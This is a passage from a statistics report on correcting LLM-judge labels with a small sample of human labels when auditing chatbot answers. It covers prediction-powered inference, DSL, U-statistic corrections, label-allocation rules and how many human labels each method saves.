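| The LLM misses most of the rare cases that the audit is about | Label by hand, concentrating on the answers most likely to contain them |
| The audit needs a correct verdict on every answer | Label by hand, at least wherever the LLM often makes mistakes |
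| People barely agree with one another | Clarify the guidelines and relabel before choosing any of the above |

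## Correcting the statistic with human labels

The auditor now has three values of τ. The LLM's labels give 0.38 on all 10,000 answers and 0.36 on the 200 that people also rated, while the human ratings of those 200 give 0.19. On the sample, then, the LLM's labels make τ 0.17 too high. If the sample is random, they should make it about 0.17 too high on the full set too, so

corrected τ = 0.38 − (0.36 − 0.19) = 0.21

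The same subtraction works for an average, a share, an AUROC or a regression slope. It requires a sample drawn with known probabilities and human labels that measure what the audit is about, since any noise or bias in those labels carries over into the result. A poor LLM makes the corrected estimate less precise but, in a large enough sample, doesn't bias it, even if the LLM's errors are related to the metric.

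The correction gives the auditor a narrower interval than the human ratings alone. With the standard errors for 200 answers from the earlier table, the corrected τ has a 95% interval of about 0.16 to 0.26, compared with 0.10 to 0.28 for the human ratings. An auditor using only human ratings would need about 800 of them to match the corrected estimate's precision.

### How much weight to give the LLM

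That gain depends on an LLM that follows the human ratings closely. With a weaker one, the difference between the two values of τ on the sample is mostly noise, and subtracting it can make the estimate worse than no LLM at all. The remedy is a weight, λ:

estimate = human estimate on the sample + λ × (LLM estimate on the other items − LLM estimate on the sample)

Setting λ = 0 gives the human estimate alone, and setting λ = 1 gives the subtraction above, apart from the small difference between "the other items" and "all items". *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, known as PPI, and a later version, PPI++, added the weight λ.

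Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, give the best weight for an average. If people label L items and U items have only an LLM label,

λ = covariance of human and LLM labels / ((1 + L/U) × variance of LLM labels)

At this weight, the variance of the estimate falls by a share r² × U/(L + U), where r is the correlation between the two sets of labels. When most items have no human label, the number of human labels needed for the same precision therefore falls by a share close to r². A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number needed by about 25%, and a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by about 9%.

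When τ is near zero, the relevant r is Spearman's correlation between the LLM's ratings and the human ratings. The table assumes 200 human ratings, 10,000 answers and normally distributed ratings. The second row uses the median pair accuracy that Lyu and Thompson found.

| LLM's pair accuracy | r | Standard error of τ, human ratings alone | With λ = 1 | With the best λ | Human ratings saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
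| 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.023 | 76% |
| 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.048 | 0.053 | 0.044 | 14% |

Full subtraction helps only if r is above about 0.5. In theory, the best weight never hurts, but the auditor has to estimate it from the same small sample. Gao and colleagues simulated data with occasional extreme values and found that the standard test based on PPI gave too many false positives when there were few human labels, partly because of the normal approximation and partly because the variance and covariance estimates were unstable. They propose a permutation test instead, which randomly flips the signs of the differences between two systems. It controlled false positives, but it has less power and assumes the differences are symmetrically distributed.

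### Correcting a share through sensitivity and specificity

For yes-or-no labels there is an older correction, which solves the formula for measured prevalence for the true value:

true prevalence = (measured prevalence + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example where the LLM accepted 62% of answers with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, this gives 0.42/0.70, or 60%, which is correct. Subtracting the LLM's bias of two percentage points also gives 60%.

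PPI needs human labels for a random sample of the items being audited. The older formula can use error rates measured on another set of items, even one with a different share of acceptable answers, provided the LLM's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both sets. Suppose the company improves its chatbot until 95% of its answers are acceptable, and the LLM's error rates don't change. The LLM will now accept 86.5%. Subtracting the old two-point bias gives 84.5%, while the formula gives the correct 95%. But better chatbots may make subtler mistakes, which the LLM would miss more often, making the earlier error rates wrong too.

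When the auditor has a random sample from the audit itself, PPI is the better choice. The table compares 95% margins for the 60% estimate, using 400 human labels and 10,000 answers.

| Method | Margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.8 |
| Subtraction with λ = 1 | ±3.8 |
| Subtraction with the best λ (0.68) | ±3.5 |
| Sensitivity and specificity, estimated from the same 400 labels | ±5.0 |

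The last method does slightly worse than ignoring the LLM, because it uses the 400 labels only to estimate error rates and not to estimate the share directly. It is also unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, since the auditor then divides by a small, uncertain number. When the label is rare, the method can give impossible values. For example, if the LLM flags 3% of answers and its specificity is 95%, the estimated share is negative.

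To correct a gap between groups, an auditor needs separate error rates for each group. In the earlier example, 20% of both travel and medical answers were unacceptable, but the LLM flagged 22% of the travel answers and 28% of the medical ones. Correcting each figure with that topic's own sensitivity and specificity gives 20% for both. If the auditor instead uses the average sensitivity (85%) and specificity (90%) across the two topics, the corrected figures are 16% and 24%, and the false gap grows from six points to eight.

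### Regressions and label probabilities

When the label is the outcome of a regression, the auditor can correct each label before running it. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) calls this approach design-based supervised learning, or DSL. For an answer that people labelled,

corrected label = prediction + (human label − prediction) / chance of selection

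An answer without a human label keeps its prediction as its corrected label. Suppose the prediction is a 0.8 chance that an answer is unacceptable, and people had a 4% chance of labelling it. They would call it acceptable, which counts as 0. If they do label it, its corrected label is 0.8 − 0.8/0.04 = −19.2. Averaged over the 4% chance of −19.2 and the 96% chance of 0.8, the corrected label is exactly 0, the same as the human label. The regression on corrected labels therefore gives the right slopes on average, however bad the predictions are.

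The predictions can come from a small model instead of directly from the LLM. DSL fits such a model to the human labels, using the LLM's label and other known facts, such as the topic, as inputs. It splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model fitted to the others, so no answer's human label influences its own prediction. If the label is an explanatory variable, corrected labels can't simply go into the regression, because the formula for the slope squares them. Computing the slope three times and subtracting, as with τ, avoids this problem.

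In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested whether such corrections work better with an LLM's probabilities than with its top label. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to state a probability for each category, and took the top label from the same output. The method can therefore be used even when a provider doesn't return the model's internal probabilities. The models classified news sentences as fact or opinion, online comments as hate speech or not, and reports of protests by type of event.

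Without human labels, using the probabilities instead of the top labels gave more accurate regressions in only five of the nine combinations of model and dataset, but with a correction it did so in all nine. Probabilities lowered the error by 3% to 21% under the plain subtraction and by 1% to 4% under DSL. The gain is probably smaller with DSL because its fitted model already corrects some of the error caused by rounding to a top label.

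Wang and Li's plain subtraction uses no weight, which fixes λ at 1. In the same experiment, when applied to top labels, it gave larger errors than human labels alone for all three models on both the comments and the protest reports. DSL beat human labels alone in all nine combinations.

On the protest reports, however, the uncorrected LLM labels gave a smaller total error than the corrected ones for every model, because with 450 human labels the correction added more error through noise than it removed by reducing bias. An auditor can't count on the bias being this small, since its size is unknown without human labels and an uncorrected interval ignores it. But the added noise explains why a correction can look disappointing when the LLM is already good.

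### Statistics built from pairs

A rank correlation compares items with each other rather than averaging over single answers. Statisticians call an average over all pairs (or triples) of items a *U-statistic*. Kendall's τ is one, and AUROC is closely related.

*Semi-Supervised U-statistics* (Kim, Wasserman and colleagues, 2024) corrects such statistics by turning them back into averages of one contribution per answer. For τ, an answer's contribution is the share of its pairs that are concordant minus the share that are discordant. In the four-answer example at the start of the report, P and S are concordant with every other answer, so they contribute 1 each. Q and R are concordant with two answers and discordant with one, so they contribute 1/3 each. The four contributions average 0.67, which is τ.

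The method has three steps:

1. Compute the statistic from the human labels in the sample.
2. Predict each answer's contribution from information available for all answers, such as the metric's score and the LLM's rating.
3. Add the average predicted contribution over all answers, and subtract the average over the sample. For a statistic built from pairs, multiply both by 2, because a change in one answer's label affects the pair from both sides.

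Kim and colleagues prove that no other method can do better in large samples if the predictions approach the best possible ones as the data grow. The potential saving is again r², here the share of the variation in contributions, rather than labels, that the cheap information explains.

In *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference*, Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) extend this to samples in which some answers are more likely to get a human label than others. They compute the statistic from LLM labels on all pairs, then add a weighted average of the human-minus-LLM difference over pairs in which people labelled both answers. Each pair's weight is 1 divided by the product of its two answers' chances of being selected for human labelling. These weights can become very large, so a few pairs may largely determine the result. Dividing by the sum of the weights, rather than by the number of pairs,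 reduces this problem.

One test of the method estimated the τ between GPT-3.5's labels and human labels of news articles as left, centre or right. The method needed about 20% fewer human labels than random labelling with no predictions, and about 10% fewer than a correction based on a random sample. The τ was between 0.3 and 0.4, so GPT-3.5 captured the broad order but got many pairs wrong.

### Choosing which answers people label

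Having people label the answers the LLM is least sure about is roughly the right rule for estimating an average. Wang, Huo and colleagues show that for τ, an answer's chance of being selected for human labeling should instead follow the expected error in its contribution.

Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, derive what this means for τ with yes-or-no labels. If p is the predicted chance that an answer is acceptable, and F is the share of answers with a lower metric score, the value of labelling it is

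p(1 − p) × (1 − 2F)²

The first part is the uncertainty about the label, and the second is the answer's distance from the middle of the metric's ranking. An answer in the middle has as many answers above it as below, so its label hardly affects τ. Each answer's chance of getting a human label should be proportional to the square root of the combined value. If two answers both have p = 0.5, one at the 90th percentile of the metric should be four times as likely to get a human label as one at the 60th.

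A rule that follows the formula exactly would give answers in the middle no chance of selection and rely too heavily on the LLM's stated uncertainty. Wang, Huo and colleagues therefore give the targeted rule a weight of 70% and random selection a weight of 30%. OPAL fits a smooth curve that turns uncertainty into a chance of selection, choosing the curve with the lowest estimated variance for a given number of labels. The smoothing protects the result from a few badly wrong uncertainty scores.

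Ma and Candès tested the τ version only in a simulation, with 20,000 items and predictions from a simple statistical model rather than an LLM. OPAL needed fewer labels than random selection or direct use of the formula. However, the τ formula printed for that simulation seems to leave out a factor of 2 in the correction term. As printed, it removes only half of the bias, even if people label every item. The estimate should be

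corrected τ = 2 × average of [pA + (human label − p) × A / chance of selection]

where A is 2F − 1, the human label is 1 or 0, and the second term applies only to answers that people labelled. An auditor who wants to use the method should check the code on a small set with complete human labels.

A sample designed for τ has few answers from the middle of the metric's range. It may therefore give less precise estimates of other statistics than a random sample of the same size, such as the share of acceptable answers or the LLM's error rate on medical questions. The stratified sample described earlier is safer when an audit reports several statistics.

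Some auditors prefer to keep labeling until the result is precise enough, rather than fix the number of labels in advance. An ordinary 95% interval isn't valid if the auditor keeps checking it and stops when it looks good, because each check is another chance for the interval to miss the true value. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) constructs intervals that remain valid whenever the auditor stops. The method also uses more human labels on the items whose labels are hardest to predict. It covers averages and shares but not τ, and it assumes that items are independent draws from an unchanging population, so an auditor should shuffle the answers first.

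### Correcting a ranking of systems

To compare two chatbots, the auditor can have both answer the same questions and correct the difference between their scores on each question. The number of human labels this saves depends on how well the differences in the LLM's scores correlate with the differences in human scores. An LLM's scores may correlate well with human scores only because both are low on hard questions. Subtracting one chatbot's score from the other's removes the effect of that shared difficulty, and the correlation may fall sharply.

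Gao, Sicilia and Shi turn this into a measure for choosing an LLM judge or another automatic metric. For each pair of systems, they square the correlation between the human and automatic score differences, then average over all pairs to get the *prediction-powered saving ratio*. A ratio of 0.40 means that the metric saves about 40% of the human labels when most items have no human label. The correlation's sign doesn't matter, because a metric that reliably runs opposite to human judgement is just as informative once λ is negative. A high ratio therefore doesn't show that a metric is safe to use without correction.

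In tests on machine translation, intervals based only on the scores of an LLM judge called GEMBA were very narrow but contained the true difference between systems about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those from human scores alone. Having people score different source texts for each system, rather than the same ones, raised the variance of the corrected difference by between 11% and 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

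A single ranked list of more than two systems can hide how uncertain their order is. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) combine a small number of human comparisons with many LLM comparisons to get corrected win rates and a joint confidence region. They use these to give each model a *rank-set*, the set of ranks it could plausibly hold. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that are clearly worse.

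Suppose three chatbots have corrected win rates of 58%, 55% and 37%, and the data can't separate the first two. Their rank-sets are {1, 2}, {1, 2} and {3}. With enough data, the rank-sets all contain the true ranks with a probability the auditor chooses. Chatzi and colleagues tested this method on votes from Chatbot Arena and found that rank-sets built from LLM comparisons alone often contradicted human preferences. For the company with two candidates at 62% and 60%, both rank-sets may well be {1, 2}.

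### How many human labels a correction saves

Published savings vary widely, and the work-task ratings gave the least encouraging result. Lyu and Thompson recalibrated each LLM's scores against the workers' ratings, which brought the average error to within 0.003 points of zero for every configuration with near-complete coverage. But the best recalibrated scores explained only 8.5% of the variation in individual ratings. By the r² rule, a correction could therefore save at most about 8.5% of the human labels, or narrow the interval by at most about 4.3%.

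They then hid some of the ratings and tried to recover the full-sample average and acceptance share from the rest. With a tuned weight, the spread of the estimates was 0.96 to 1.02 times that from human ratings alone. With λ = 1, it was up to 1.8 times as large, and offsetting that would take more than three times as many human ratings. Recalibrating within the labelled sample before correcting made the intervals 2% to 12% wider. A simple word-count model did about as well as the LLMs.

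Recalibration can also correct the average score while leaving other statistics wrong. After the average was corrected, the estimated share of answers scoring 7 or above was still off by 10.7 percentage points for the median configuration. Directly predicting the probability of a score of 7 or above reduced the error to 0.1 points or less. A constant prediction that ignored the LLM also reduced the error to that level, so a corrected overall share is not evidence that the LLM's labels contain useful information.

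Noise in the ratings from single workers is part of the problem. At a reliability of 0.50, the correlation cannot exceed the earlier ceiling of 0.71, so even a perfect LLM would reduce the number of human labels needed by only half.

*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that a correction can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. For example, suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong and the judge mislabels 5% of all answers. At best, the judge flags every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones. Half of its flags are then false, r² is 0.47, and the correction reduces the number of human labels needed by 47%. This limit matters most for audits of the newest models, for which a much more accurate judge may not exist. It doesn't apply when something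 such as a reference answer makes the judge more accurate than the model.

Other audits have saved more than Lyu and Thompson's, though the figures use different baselines:

| Study and data | Statistic | Human labels saved | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and Thompson, work tasks | Average, acceptance share | At most about 8% | Human labels alone |
| Wang, Huo and colleagues, news articles | Kendall's τ | About 20% | Human labels alone |
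| Wang and Li, protest reports | Regression slopes | Roughly 30% | Human labels alone, with no fitted model |
| Ma and Candès, chest X-rays | Odds ratio between age groups | Up to nearly two-thirds | Human labels alone |
| Gao, Hu and colleagues, Chatbot Arena votes | Average | About 21% | The best competing correction |

The figure for Wang and Li comes from comparing their errors using DSL and label probabilities with their errors using human labels alone. It probably overstates the LLM's benefit a little, because DSL's fitted model also uses the explanatory variables, which could have improved the human-only estimate without any LLM.

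The X-ray result used an image classifier built for the task, and OPAL selected which images experts would read. Patients under 40 made up only a fifth of the data, so directing labels to the right group helped a lot. On a harder cancer-imaging task, the simpler rule of labelling the most uncertain images saved almost no labels. In the last row, the new method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 0.10 wide, and the best competitor needed about 1,100. That competitor also used the LLM's labels, so the 21% is the saving over another LLM-assisted method, not over labelling by hand.

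No single correction is best in every case. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared PPI and DSL across several datasets. Both had little bias when there were many expert labels. DSL often removed more bias and was more precise, but its performance varied more across datasets. This greater variation fits how the methods work, since DSL has to learn a model from the same few human labels that PPI uses only for the subtraction.

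### When labelling by hand is as good

With r = 0.3, 400 human labels with the correction give about the same precision as 440 without it. If an expert can rate 40 more answers in an afternoon, doing so may be cheaper than running an LLM on the full set and documenting it.

The factor U/(L + U) also shrinks the saving as the sample becomes a larger part of the data. An auditor who has people rate 250 of 500 answers gets only half of the r² saving, and it may be simpler to have them rate the other 250 too.

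With only a few dozen human labels, the weight λ and the confidence interval are both unreliable, and an estimate from the human labels alone is easier to defend. The same problem occurs in much larger samples when a label is rare. In the earlier stratified sample of 400, the estimate of 450 missed answers would be imprecise for any λ. Collecting more human labels among the unflagged answers would make it precise.

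A pilot gives only a rough idea of whether a correction is likely to be worthwhile. If 100 answers give a correlation of 0.5 between the LLM and human labels, the 95% interval for the true correlation runs from about 0.34 to 0.63, so the saving could be from 11% to 40%.
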